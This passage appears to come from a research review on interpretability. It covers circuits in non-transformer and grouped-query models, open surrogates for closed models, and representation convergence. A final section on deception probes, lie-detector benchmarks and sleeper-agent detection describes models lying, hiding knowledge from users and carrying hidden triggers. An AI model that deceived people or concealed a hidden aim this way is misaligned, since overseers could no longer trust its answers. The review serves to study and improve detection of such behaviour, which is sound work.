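| Based | 98.5 | 7.4 | 98.5 | 7.1 |
| Mamba | 90.3 | 4.9 | 5.4 | 90.3 |
| DeltaNet | 84.8 | 1.3 | 0.5 | 84.7 |
| Hyena | 29.9 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 29.9 |

When Arora and colleagues patched activations within a single Mamba layer, they found the same two steps as in induction. The short convolution moves the key's information to a later token, and the recurrent state does the lookup. Mamba couldn't learn the task without a convolution at least two tokens wide. Only one of the trained Mambas moved that information to the value's position, which fits the delay Wang and colleagues saw in a real language model.

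Architecture doesn't fully determine the mechanism either. Arora and colleagues also designed a harder task in which a key and its value need not be adjacent. Without its short convolution, Mamba still learned this task, using a two-layer induction circuit like a transformer's. So a small change in design can change which mechanism a model uses, and accuracy alone may not reveal the difference.

### Grouped-query attention

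Transformers also differ from one another in how their attention heads share information. In standard multi-head attention, every head i computes its own queries Q, keys K and values V:

head(i) = softmax( Q(i)·K(i)ᵀ / √d ) · V(i),

where d is the width of a head. A chatbot has to store the keys and values of all earlier tokens, which takes a lot of memory. Grouped-query attention saves memory by giving several query heads the same keys and values. With groups of r query heads, the formula becomes

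head(i) = softmax( Q(i)·K(g)ᵀ / √d ) · V(g), where g is i/r rounded down.

Each layer of Qwen2.5-1.5B, for example, has 12 query heads but only two key-value heads. Query heads 0 to 5 share one key-value head, and query heads 6 to 11 share the other.

Venkatesh (2026), in *Architecture, Not Scale*, argues that grouped-query attention makes models easier to interpret. The study compares three Qwen2.5 models, which use this design, with three Pythia models, which use multi-head attention. Venkatesh ablates attention heads one after another, starting with the most important, and counts how many it takes to destroy 80% of the model's performance on a task. The tasks are indirect object identification, induction on random tokens, and recall of simple facts. Venkatesh tests fact recall twice, once with all the facts the given model knew and once with only the facts that all three models in its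 family knew.

| Heads to ablate for 80% damage | Indirect object | Induction | Facts the model knew | Facts the family shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 5 | No circuit found | 135 | 135 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2 | 22 | 36 | 50 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 3 | 28 | 4 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 | 6 | 1 | 1 |

(For facts on Qwen2.5-0.5B, the table by Venkatesh gives one head, but the text gives eight.)

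At about 1.5 billion parameters, induction takes 22 ablations on Pythia and six on Qwen2.5, while shared facts take 50 on Pythia and one on Qwen2.5. Venkatesh concludes that attention type is a better predictor than model size of how concentrated a circuit is. Since most leading models now use grouped-query attention or something similar, this would be good news for anyone analysing them.

### Fewer ablations or clearer circuits?

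The counts use different units. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, ablating one key-value head disables all six query heads that depend on it. If the induction test worked this way, its six ablations disabled up to 36 query heads, more than the 22 heads counted in Pythia-1.4B. Those 22 heads are about 6% of Pythia-1.4B's 384, while six key-value heads are about 11% of Qwen2.5-1.5B's 56. Several of the six ablations may have targeted the same key-value head, so the true share could be much lower, but the published counts don't establish that induction is more concentrated in Qwen2.5.

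This correction can't explain the gap for facts, because one key-value head out of 56 is still very few. In both larger Qwen2.5 models, that head is in layer 0, the first layer, and every later layer depends on its output. Destroying part of that output may simply break the model, which wouldn't show how the model handles facts.

The published lists of important heads support this suspicion. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the top five heads for identifying indirect objects are heads 6 to 10 of layer 0, and the top head for recalling facts is head 6 of the same layer. These five heads share one key-value head. In Qwen2.5-7B, the top heads for the two tasks are heads 0 to 5 of layer 0, which also share one. Tracking who gave what to whom has little in common with recalling the capital of France, so a component that is important for both probably does something much more general.

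As a control, Venkatesh ablated a random head from a middle layer, which did no damage. This shows that the models can tolerate losing a middle-layer head, but not that the layer-0 head is specific to these tasks. A better control would be to measure how well the model still predicts ordinary text without the layer-0 head. It would also help to replace the head's values with their average instead of zeros, because zeros can push later layers into states that did not occur in training, much as black squares do in an image model.

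This objection does not apply to the induction result, since the heads with the strongest induction pattern in Qwen2.5-1.5B are around layers 14 to 20. However, the unequal units affect this result the most.

Pythia's results also depend heavily on which facts are tested. Pythia-6.9B takes four ablations on the facts it answered correctly and 93 on the easier facts that all the Pythia models answered correctly. These shared sets differ between families, with 84 facts for Pythia and 230 for Qwen2.5, and the two families were given different styles of prompt. The comparison of 50 with one therefore doesn't use the same questions.

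Venkatesh also argues that Qwen2.5's circuits are more stable, because the same heads matter for both sets of facts, whereas the heads that matter in Pythia change between sets. But the two sets overlap much more for Qwen2.5. The shared facts make up between 70% and 86% of what each Qwen2.5 model knew, but 32% for Pythia-1.4B and 24% for Pythia-6.9B. For Pythia-160M, where the figure is 92%, the count is 135 in both tests. A head whose removal breaks the whole model would also look stable, because it would matter for any set of facts.

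Even if grouped-query circuits turn out to be concentrated, they may not be easier to understand. The six query heads in a group still produce six different attention patterns, and each can use the shared values for a different purpose. Finding the bottleneck narrows the search but doesn't show what information passes through it.

### The opposite pattern for single heads

Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, silenced the outputs of individual heads at three depths in six models. They used 30 problems that each model had solved and recorded the largest share of answers that any one head could change:

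| Model | Attention, as labelled in the study | Answers changed by the most important head |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Multi-head | 63% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | Multi-head | 47% |
| Gemma-1-2B | Multi-head | 43% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Multi-head | 43% |
| Gemma-2-2B | Grouped-query | 20% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Grouped-query | 20% |

The Qwen2.5 models are wrongly labeled as multi-head. Venkatesh lists two key-value heads for the 12 query heads of Qwen2.5-1.5B and describes the whole family as grouped-query. With the labels corrected, the grouped-query models score 63%, 43%, 20% and 20%, and the two remaining multi-head models score 47% and 43%. The original labels made single heads appear to matter more with multi-head attention, the reverse of what Venkatesh reports, but the corrected scores show no such pattern. The other labels are worth checking too.

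The samples are also small. A rate of 43% is 13 of 30 answers, and 20% is six. Taking the maximum rate across heads favours models in which the study tested more heads. Usama and Chang caution that silencing a whole head disrupts the model broadly, so the rates reflect a head's general importance and not its role in reasoning.

Even with correct labels, the two studies might not have contradicted each other, because they remove different components. The first removes a shared key-value head, which affects every query head in its group. The second silences one query head, and the others in its group keep the same keys and values, so they may be able to take over its role. A grouped-query model could therefore be fragile in the first test and robust in the second.

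Pythia and Qwen2.5 also differ in their training data, tokenizer and training recipe, as Venkatesh acknowledges, so even a perfect ablation test couldn't show that attention caused the difference. Researchers would need two models with the same training but different kinds of attention. Converting an existing model would take less compute than training two from scratch. Ainslie and colleagues, who introduced grouped-query attention in 2023, trained grouped-query models from multi-head ones this way. Running the ablations on a Pythia model before and after conversion, and giving the unconverted copy some extra training too, would come much closer to isolating the effect of attention.

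### Hybrids and mixtures of experts

Some models combine several kinds of layer, and a circuit can run through more than one kind. Based, the design that did nearly as well as the transformer in the lookup test, alternates short convolutions with linear attention. The convolution joins the key to the value, as the previous-token head does in a transformer, and linear attention performs the lookup. When Arora and colleagues replaced the short convolution with a long one, Based mostly failed at the task. Searching only the attention layers would have missed the convolution, which is half of this circuit.

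Based is a small model that learned a single artificial task, so we can't infer from it how a large hybrid such as Qwen3.5-9B divides the work between its two kinds of layer. Both kinds might be able to continue a repeated pattern. Ablating the attention heads could then leave the behaviour intact even if the model normally relies on them, because the other layers would continue the pattern instead. Ablating each kind of layer alone and then both together would show whether this happens.

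In mixture-of-experts models such as Mixtral, a router chooses experts for each token at each layer, so the same task may use different experts on different inputs. Ablating one expert directly affects only the tokens routed to it. An ablation in an early layer can also change the router's choices in later layers, so a drop in performance might come from losing the ablated component or from sending tokens to the wrong experts. Researchers can separate these two effects by repeating the ablation with the router's original choices held fixed.

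## Can an open model stand in for a closed one?

Most of the tools in the earlier sections need access to a model's weights or activations. Anyone can download and inspect open-weight models such as Llama and Qwen, but the most capable models are mostly closed. They run on their developers' servers, and outsiders see only the output. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) found no closed model whose internal states outsiders can access.

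An outside safety researcher who wants to know why a closed model behaves as it does often studies an open one and hopes the findings carry over. If they don't, an audit could miss a dangerous mechanism that exists only in the closed model.

### What an outsider can measure

Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Fidelity*, compared eleven models: four from the Llama family, four from Qwen, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. Their main test was BoolQ, with 3,270 prompts that each contain a short passage and a question to answer with "true" or "false". The developers of these models return the probabilities of the likeliest next tokens, which is enough to compute the log-odds

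ℓ = log P(true) − log P(false).

The Claude and GPT-5 models return no probabilities, so the study leaves them out.

Chlenski and colleagues deleted one sentence of the prompt at a time and recorded the change in the log-odds to find out which sentences matter. They then compared pairs of models using the squared correlation r², the share of the variation in one model's values that is explained by a straight-line fit to the other's values. Prediction fidelity is the r² between two models' log-odds across prompts. Attribution fidelity is the r² between the changes in their log-odds when sentences are deleted, across 27,516 sentences.

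The log-odds also have a simple meaning inside the model. If z is the final vector and v is the difference between the output vectors for "true" and "false", then ℓ = z·v. Let Δz be the final vector with a sentence minus the final vector without it. The sentence's effect is

Δℓ = Δz·v = |Δz| · |v| · cos(Δz, v),

so it depends on the size of the shift and on its alignment with v.

Suppose v has length 2 in two models and a deletion shifts each model's final vector by 3. If the cosine is 0.4 in model A and −0.1 in model B, the effect is 3 · 2 · 0.4 = 2.4 in A and 3 · 2 · (−0.1) = −0.6 in B. Both models start with log-odds of 3, or a 95% probability of "true". Deleting the sentence lowers A's probability to 65% and raises B's to 97%. The sentence therefore supports the answer in A and slightly opposes it in B, even though the deletion moved both vectors equally far.

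### Agreement on answers and on reasons

The table shows the median r² over pairs of models. The "hosted" models are the six that Chlenski and colleagues could reach only through a developer's interface. Three of them are large Llamas, so only half the group is closed.

| What the study compares | Two open models | Open and hosted | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers (prediction fidelity) | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.72 |
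| Effects of deleting sentences (attribution fidelity) | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| Attention to each sentence | 0.90 | | |
| Size of the internal shift | 0.84 | | |
| Alignment of the shift with v | 0.20 | | |
| One model's attention with the other's deletion effects | 0.005 | 0.001 | 0.002 |

The open models attend to much the same sentences, but their attention barely predicts the effect of removing a sentence. Part of the reason is that attention weights can't be negative, while a sentence can count for or against an answer. When Chlenski and colleagues ignored the sign of the effects, average attention explained 20% of the variation in their size, or 14% for sentences in the passage alone. Attention therefore contains some information about how much a sentence matters, but hardly any about which answer it favours.

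Poor agreement on alignment can't fully explain the low attribution fidelity, although Chlenski and colleagues link the two. On passage sentences, the open models' alignments have an r² of only 0.14, while their deletion effects have an r² of 0.39. This is probably because a sentence that barely moves the final vector counts as much as any other when cosines are compared, but adds little when effects are compared.

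An r² of 0.45 is well above chance but well below the maximum that noise allows. Repeated runs of the same models agree closely enough that any pair could have reached at least 0.91. To estimate chance, Chlenski and colleagues shuffled one model's effects among sentences with the same role and position in prompts where the models gave the same answers. The r² after shuffling was 0.175, nearly all of it from the question, because deleting the question moves every model away from its answer. For passage sentences, the r² was 0.40 before shuffling and 0.02 after, so an open model does contain information about which evidence another model uses. The agreement is much weaker for single words, with an r² of 0.17.

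Belonging to the same family helped only a little. The median attribution fidelity was 0.49 within families and 0.44 across them.

### Holding the correct answer fixed

Much of the gap between 0.72 and 0.45 comes from how prediction fidelity is measured, rather than from models agreeing on the answer for different reasons. Suppose two models give log-odds of about 5 when the correct answer is "true" and about −5 when it is "false", with unrelated fluctuations of about 2. Their r² is about 0.74 because both separate true from false, even though their log-odds are uncorrelated within each group. Deletion effects don't get this boost, because each one compares a prompt with a shortened version of itself.

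Chlenski and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with the correct answer held fixed:

| Prompts | Prediction fidelity | Attribution fidelity | Pairs in which prediction fidelity is higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.72 | 0.45 | 55 of 55 |
| Correct answer "true" | 0.50 | 0.43 | 52 of 55 |
| Correct answer "false" | 0.41 | 0.43 | 19 of 55 |
| "True", and both models right | 0.21 | 0.56 | 3 of 55 |
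| "False", and both models right | 0.20 | 0.51 | 2 of 55 |

The gap nearly disappears when each answer is analyzed separately, and it reverses when the analysis is also limited to cases where both models are right. The last two rows exaggerate the reversal somewhat. When both models are right about a true statement, their log-odds are all positive, and this narrower range lowers r² even if the models are as closely related as before. Still, the results don't support a general rule that models agree more on answers than on reasons. Prediction fidelity remains a good way to choose a surrogate, because the pairs with the highest prediction fidelity nearly always had the highest attribution fidelity too (a rank correlation of 0.94).

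### When Qwen explains GPT-4o

Agreement varied much more between prompts than the averages show. Chlenski and colleagues ranked prompts by how strongly Qwen2.5-14B's answer depended on a single sentence of the passage. In the top third, Qwen's most important sentence was also GPT-4o's in 82% of cases. Guessing would match in 29%, and picking the sentence that shares the most words with the question would match in 63%. In the other two thirds, Qwen matched in only 47%. The pattern was similar for the other hosted models and when a small Llama was the surrogate. Choosing the prompts on which the surrogate was most confident didn't help, because a model can be confident without relying on any one sentence.

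Deleting text from the passage works mainly when the answer is "true", because a passage often states a true fact in one sentence. A "false" answer may depend on information missing from the passage, which can't be found by deleting text.

The closed model's mistakes matter most for safety, and the open model is a poor guide to them, especially when it doesn't make the same ones. When a hosted model was wrong and Qwen made the same mistake, the same sentence was most important to both in 66–80% of cases, even though the prompts came from Qwen's best third. When Qwen got the answer right, the figure fell to 40–49%.

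Agreement was also low when Chlenski and colleagues reworded the instructions instead of deleting evidence. On 400 harder questions, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 had a prediction fidelity of 0.84, but the r² between their reactions to the new wording was only about 0.10. So even closed models from the same developer may respond quite differently to the same change in instructions.

All these tests cover only one-word answers, so they don't show whether an open model can stand in for a closed one that writes a long chain of reasoning or acts as an agent.

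### Do models converge on the same representations?

Some researchers expect open and closed models to become more alike internally as they improve. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which says that networks with different designs, data and training goals converge on a shared statistical model of reality as they become more capable. Barez and colleagues use "strong universality" to mean that models converge on the same representations, and "weak universality" to mean that they converge only on the same algorithms. They consider the evidence for the weak version better. If only the weak version holds, detailed findings about one model may not apply to models from another family.

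The standard measure of such convergence is centred kernel alignment, or CKA. Researchers run both models on the same n inputs and put the activations into matrices X and Y, with one row per input. After subtracting each column's mean, they compute

CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / ( ‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖ ),

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. This is equivalent to listing how similar every pair of inputs is inside each model and comparing the two lists. CKA is 1 if the lists match up to a constant factor. Rotating a model's coordinates doesn't change it, and the models can have different widths.

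For example, two models could read four reviews in this order: a positive and a negative film review, then a positive and a negative book review. Model A stores only the topic, as 1, 1, −1, −1. Model B stores the topic in one coordinate and the tone in another, as 1, −1, 1, −1. If X holds A's values and Y holds B's, YᵀX has entries 4 and 0, so the numerator of CKA is 16. The denominator is 4 · √32, or about 22.6, which gives a CKA of 0.71. The score is below 1 because B stores tone as well as the topic both models share.

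### High similarity early, low similarity late

Usama and Chang, who ran the experiment on single attention heads in the last section, also used CKA to compare 14 language models on 800 reasoning problems. They split each model's layers at the point where a probe could first predict better than chance whether the model would answer correctly. The average CKA was 0.875 before this point and 0.274 after it. They conclude that models encode their input in similar ways but compute their answers differently, so findings about early circuits should transfer between models better than findings about late ones.

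The 0.274 figure needs checking because the same paper reports a CKA of 0.917 for "deep layers" in another measurement. The two figures may cover different layers, but the paper doesn't explain the difference.

Usama and Chang then trained a probe on one model to predict whether that model would solve a problem, and tested it on another model. It was right 66% of the time, only about three points better than always guessing the more common outcome (62.9%). Shuffled labels gave 55%. When they removed the directions that the probes used, just 1.5% of the models' answers changed, or 5.5% in a test with more problems. The information that transferred seems to have little influence on the answers.

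The result hardest to reconcile with the hypothesis is that untrained, random networks had a higher average CKA (0.864) than trained ones (0.612). Even untrained transformers share residual connections, normalisation and the rule that tokens cannot attend to later ones, and they tend to give similar texts similar activations. The trained models' CKA of 0.875 in the early layers is only slightly above the random average, so it is weak evidence that they learned the same things.

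This doesn't refute the hypothesis, and Usama and Chang say their results only limit its scope. Two random networks may be similar because both preserve the surface features of the text, while two trained networks may be similar because both represent its meaning. CKA can't distinguish these two kinds of similarity.

### How the hypothesis can be defended

The hypothesis predicts that similarity grows with capability, and an average over 14 models of up to 14 billion parameters doesn't test this. Defenders can also argue that late layers have to differ because each model prepares its output for its own vocabulary, while the hypothesis concerns how models represent the world. The probe test may also have been too strict, because two models can hold the same information in different coordinates, and Usama and Chang describe no step that translates one model's activations into the other's.

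Another reply is that CKA is the wrong measure. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that wider networks get higher scores even when their activations are unrelated. If both models spread their activations over about 100 effective dimensions, CKA is about 0.50 by chance on 201 inputs and 0.13 on 800. Picking the best match among many layers raises the score further in deeper networks. Gröger and colleagues estimated the chance level by shuffling how the inputs were paired, then rescaled the scores so that chance became zero.

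Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of an image model and a language model, using pictures and their captions. It lowered the correlation between CKA and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45. But a different measure, which counts how many of an input's ten nearest neighbours are the same in both models, still had a correlation of about 0.85 with capability. They therefore defend a weaker "Aristotelian" hypothesis, in which models become more similar in which inputs they place close together, but not in the distances between inputs. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) also argues that relations between inputs converge while distances don't.

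Random networks are still a problem when we compare neighbours instead. Usama and Chang found a neighbour overlap of 0.59 for random networks and 0.44 for trained ones. Chance alone would give an overlap below 0.01, with five neighbours among 800 problems. Comparisons between pictures and captions are better evidence, because an untrained image model and an untrained language model receive completely different inputs and so have no shared surface features to preserve.

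The original hypothesis may also still hold after the correction. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) found that correcting the best match over all layers can reverse a trend. On the first Llama models, the correction changed the correlation between CKA and model size from 0.68 to −0.85. When the paper used the middle or last layer instead of the best match, the corrected trend kept its direction. It concludes that convergence of the whole representation remains an open question.

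Shi and colleagues also reply to *Back into Plato's Cave*, a study in which the neighbour overlap collapsed on larger sets of inputs. Ten neighbours are the closest 1% of 1,000 inputs but the closest 0.001% of a million, so the test is much finer on the larger set. If the number of neighbours grows with the set, the overlap stays nearly stable.

### From similar representations to transferable tools

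Even if models converge, a surrogate must also use its representation in the same way as the closed model. In the example of the two models, the effect of deleting the sentence depended on v as well as on the shift. Chlenski and colleagues found that, across ten pairs of open models, CKA closely tracked prediction fidelity but did not predict attribution fidelity.

Translating one model's activations into another's can help an open model stand in for a closed one. In *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) used unlabelled prompts to fit linear maps between the residual streams of 110 pairs of models from five families. They used these maps to transfer a direction that controls refusal, a direction for correctness and a probe for sentiment, and tested the refusal direction by adding and removing it in the new model. How well the transferred tools worked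 depended on the prompts used to fit the map. The map can fail if those prompts don't cover the relevant behaviour, which may explain why earlier attempts failed on new topics.

This result is more hopeful than the three-point gain from Usama and Chang's probe, but the method needs access to the internals of both models. An outsider therefore couldn't use it to move a probe from an open model to a closed one, though a developer could use it to move a safety probe from one of its own closed models to the next.

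### Proxies and other architectures

Barez and colleagues discuss a related problem with proxy models, their term for sparse autoencoders and similar networks that imitate a model's internal computation in a more readable form. A proxy can produce the same output as the original model through a different computation. If researchers find no deception circuit in the proxy, the original model may still have one. The argument is even stronger for an open surrogate, because nobody trained it to reproduce the closed model's activations.

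Barez and colleagues suggest interchange intervention as one remedy. Researchers copy an internal value from one run of the model into another and check whether the output changes as the proxy predicts. They could use this to test a proxy or even train a better one. But it requires access to the original model's internals, so only the developer of a closed model, or an auditor the developer lets in, could do it.

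Barez and colleagues also ask how much of interpretability would carry over to other architectures. They say attempts to adapt transformer tools to Mamba and RWKV have had mixed success. It is still unclear whether these models use superposition to store many features in their recurrent state, or how to trace a cause through many updates to that state. CNNs might have more clearly separated circuits because their filters are local, but large studies of modern CNNs are rare.

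Developers of closed models often keep the architecture secret as well as the weights, so an outsider who studies an open transformer may not know whether the closed model has the same kinds of layers.

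## Do detectors of deception and hidden aims carry over to other models?

A deceptive model may write text that looks honest, so safety researchers also look for signs of deception in its activations. When they ask whether a detector carries over to another model, they may mean one of three things. Refitting means using the same method to fit a new detector on the new model's activations. Mapping means translating an existing detector into the new model's coordinates, so that researchers don't have to collect labelled lies from that model. Transferring a verdict means using tests on one model to judge whether another is safe, or whether the same tools would expose a hidden aim in it.

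Refitting a detector on each new model has worked for many models, though often only for the kind of lie in the training data. Detectors mapped from one model to another do well at detecting properties of the prompt but worse at detecting the model's own behaviour. Hardly any evidence supports transferring a verdict about one model to another.

### Refusal in many chat models

The best-known success of refitting concerns refusal. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) reports that in each chat model tested, one direction in the activations controlled whether the model refused harmful requests. The direction differs from model to model, but the same procedure found it in all of them.

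Later work found more than one refusal direction. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) identified cones of up to five dimensions in all the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models tested, and every direction inside a cone strengthens refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal and found a different direction for each. The directions for safety refusals were more similar to one another than to those for refusals of unclear or impossible requests. So the method carries over to other models, but the direction it finds may be only part of the mechanism.

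Refusal is also much easier to label than lying. A reader can tell from the text whether a model refused, but a false statement is a lie only if the model has the right answer, which the text may not show.

### The same deception recipe on Gemma and Llama

Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, studied a common way to train deception probes. They instructed a model to be honest or deceptive, gave it the same factual statement in both cases, and trained a probe to tell the two cases apart. They left out the last five tokens of the statement so that the probe couldn't simply detect whether the statement was true.

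On Gemma 2 9B, the standard version of the probe had an average AUROC of 0.689 (0.5 is guessing) across ten sets of lies. It did almost perfectly (0.984) when the prompt openly told the model to lie. When the model was pressured to contradict facts it had learned, the score was 0.374, so the probe tended to rank honest answers as more deceptive than lies.

Natarajan and colleagues then trained 2,000 probes with different settings. The wording of the two instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in the probes' scores, and the choice among three layers explained only 2.7%. When they repeated this analysis on Llama 3.3 70B, wording explained 71.0%. Wording therefore mattered about equally on both models, but the same wording may not work best on both.

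Instructions tailored to particular kinds of deception did better. The best single wording raised Gemma's average to 0.721, and the best wording for each set raised it to 0.797. The second figure is optimistic because Natarajan and colleagues chose each set's wording after seeing the scores, and picking the best of 23 wordings would produce some gain even if their scores differed only by chance.

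### Liars' Bench on four models

Liars' Bench (Kretschmar et al., 2025) allows a broader comparison. It contains 72,863 lies and honest answers that four open-weight models generated. An answer counts as a lie if it contradicts the answer the model consistently gives when nothing pushes it to lie.

In *The Geometry of Lies*, Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) report the scores of the benchmark's own probe, which reads a fairly early layer (layer 20 of 80 in Llama), and also refit the same kind of probe at each model's middle layer. The benchmark covers different settings for different models, so for each model the table also gives Llama's average over only that model's settings, calculated from the published scores.

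| Model | Settings | Early layer | Llama, same settings | Middle layer | Llama, same settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 5 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 3 | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.86 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 24B | 4 | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.77 | 0.73 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 3 | 0.53 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.76 |

Llama's early-layer average is much higher than those of the other three models, but for Qwen and Mistral the gap comes from which settings were averaged. Llama's probe scored at least 0.93 in three settings, but only 0.41 and 0.12 in two where the model hides what it knows from a user with harmful intent. Qwen's average includes both of those hard settings and only one of the easy ones. Gemma's average covers only the three settings that were easy on Llama, so its low score reflects a real difference between the two models.

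At the middle layer, Gemma catches up with Llama and Qwen becomes the one that differs. A researcher who tried only one layer would draw the wrong conclusion about at least one of these models. Natarajan and colleagues may have found little effect from the choice of layer because they compared only layers 20, 25 and 31.

A probe with a good AUROC can still miss every lie in practice. In the setting where Llama denies knowing the answer to a hazardous question, the middle-layer probe had an AUROC of 0.936. But it flagged none of the 139 lies when its threshold was set to flag 1% of the model's answers to ordinary instructions. The lies usually scored higher than the honest answers in the same setting, but not high enough to cross a threshold set on different text.

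### New kinds of lie

In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained small neural networks as lie detectors on the same four models. With plenty of data and access to hidden layers, the detectors averaged 0.99 on new examples of the kind of lie they were trained on, but only 0.67 on other kinds. More training data often lowered the score on other kinds, probably because the detectors became more specialised. When a recipe fails on a new model, researchers should check whether the kind of lie changed too.

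The benefit of seeing a model's internals also varied between models. A detector that read only the text of the reply scored 0.91 on Gemma and 0.78 on Mistral. Full access added 0.08 on Gemma and 0.21 on Mistral, so a rule about how much access auditors need that suits one model could be wrong for another.

How well a detector transfers from one type of lie to another can also depend on the model. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) trained detectors on one dataset of lies and tested them on another. The detectors transferred reasonably well on Llama, but on Qwen, a threshold that caught 90% of the lies also flagged more than 30% of the truthful answers.

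Al Zami and colleagues tried to build a deception detector without labelled lies. They had each model play deceptive and honest characters and used the difference between the average activations for the two roles as the detector. Its score averaged 0.90 on Llama and Gemma and 0.76 on Mistral, but 0.44 on Qwen. They suspected that Qwen role-played poorly, since it stayed fully in character in only 28% of its answers. A new set of prompts raised this to 69%, but the detector still did worse than an ordinary probe, and the reason is unknown.

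Even on Llama, this detector seems to respond largely to wording. Al Zami and colleagues tested it on cases where the model always replied "I do not know the answer", sometimes truthfully and sometimes as a lie. The detector scored 0.721, which isn't clearly better than chance, since about 2.5% of random directions scored 0.733 or more. They then built another direction from questions that the model could answer and questions that nobody could. It beat random directions clearly on Llama and Mistral and narrowly on Qwen, but failed on Gemma, where the test had only 34 lies.

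### Reusing a probe on a model's descendants

A detector sometimes works on another model without refitting or mapping, because one model descends from the other. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes for harmful requests on four Llama and Qwen base models. He then applied them unchanged to two descendants of each: the developer's chat model and a version that DeepSeek had trained on a stronger model's written reasoning.

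The direction from safe to unsafe prompts had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees in the descendants. If a direction rotates by θ and nothing else changes, a fixed probe keeps cos θ of the separation between the two groups, or about 82% at 35 degrees. In the reasoning models, the probes kept 88% to 98% of the separation, and the AUROC changed by at most 0.011. A measurable change in a model's internals therefore doesn't mean an old probe has stopped working. But the probes also flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sounded harmful, so this weakness carried over too.

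A shared base model seems to matter for hidden aims too. Tsatsos quotes earlier work on sleeper agents, which are models trained to behave normally until a trigger appears. In that work, directions for detecting one sleeper agent also worked on others with the same base model, even when their hidden goals differed, but not on those with a different base model.

### Translating a probe

Models built on different base models don't share coordinates, so a direction copied from one to another should fail. *Activation Steering for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2025) took a refusal direction from LLaDA-8B, a diffusion language model, and applied it to Llama 3 8B, where it had no effect. The paper concludes that the direction is specific to diffusion models, but a refusal direction copied between two separately trained ordinary transformers would probably have failed too.

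A fairer test first translates the activations with a linear map, as Armstrong and colleagues did. If a matrix N, fitted on neutral texts, predicts model A's activations from model B's, then h(A) ≈ N·h(B), apart from a constant. A probe w on model A computes w·h(A). Since

w·(N·h(B)) = (Nᵀw)·h(B),

the translated probe is Nᵀw, as *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) explains.

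Alpman and Altun (2026), in *Train Once, Transfer Where?*, did this for 30 pairs of models from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama and OLMo families. They used 600 neutral sentences and allowed only rotations, which preserve the angles between activations. More flexible maps matched the neutral sentences better, but they distorted the probe's direction, and the probe transferred less well.

The translated probes distinguished unsafe prompts from safe ones with an AUROC of 0.97, compared with 0.98 for probes trained on the target model. For sycophancy, where the model changes its answer to agree with the user, AUROC fell from 0.78 to 0.71 with a difference-of-means probe and from 0.82 to 0.62 with logistic regression. The logistic probe lost more than 60% of its advantage over chance (0.5).

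Part of the problem is that different models give in to the user on different prompts, whereas an unsafe prompt is unsafe for every model. Agreement between the models in this test was weak (a score of 0.26, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), so even a perfectly translated detector for model A would make mistakes about model B. On the full set of prompts, though, most of the difference-of-means probe's loss came from a poorly translated direction. Lying also varies by model, so sycophancy is probably a better guide than unsafe prompts to how well deception probes carry over.

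Translating a probe also saves little labelling. A new probe trained on about four labelled prompts from the target model matched the translated probe on unsafe prompts, and one trained on about 21 matched it on a test of truthfulness. Alpman and Altun therefore recommend translation mainly when the original labelled texts are no longer available.

### Rift and the inverted probe

Nyoma (2026), in *Rift*, applied a different kind of mapping directly to lies. He chose 48 neutral anchor prompts and described every activation h by its cosine similarity to the activations a₁ to a₄₈ that the same model produces on the anchors:

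code(h) = [ cos(h, a₁), cos(h, a₂), …, cos(h, a₄₈) ].

Each activation is then represented by a code of 48 numbers, whatever the model's width. If an activation in Qwen is close to the first anchor and far from the second, the matching activation in another model should be too, provided the models organise texts in similar ways.

Nyoma tested Qwen2.5-1.5B, Phi-3-mini and SmolLM2-1.7B on 24 facts. He got honest answers by asking a plain question, and lies by telling the model to play a character in a story where the fact was false. Probes trained on one model's codes had AUROCs of 0.87 to 0.98 on the other two, averaging 0.933. The average was 0.821 when he also switched the lie prompts from role-play to a bluffing game.

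The role-play prompts are longer than the plain questions, so a probe might detect prompt length instead of lying. As a control, Nyoma padded the honest prompts with neutral filler until the lengths matched. Transfer between Qwen and SmolLM2 stayed at 0.87 to 0.90, but transfer from Qwen to Phi-3 fell from 0.96 to nearly 0.

A probe that had relied only on length would fall to 0.5 when the lengths match. A score near 0 means the probe still separates lies from honest answers in Phi-3 but ranks almost every honest answer as more deceptive than the lies. The filler itself may be responsible, though Nyoma does not settle whether it is. With filler added, the codes for honest answers and lies were 0.35 apart in Phi-3 and only about 0.10 apart in the other models.

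The control therefore shows that an irrelevant change to the prompt can reverse the result, though it doesn't prove that the original probe measured length. This makes the 0.96 weak evidence that Qwen and Phi-3 represent deception in the same way. Adding the same filler to the honest and deceptive prompts would help separate the effect of padding from the effect of lying. Nyoma suggests another control that uses only the answer.

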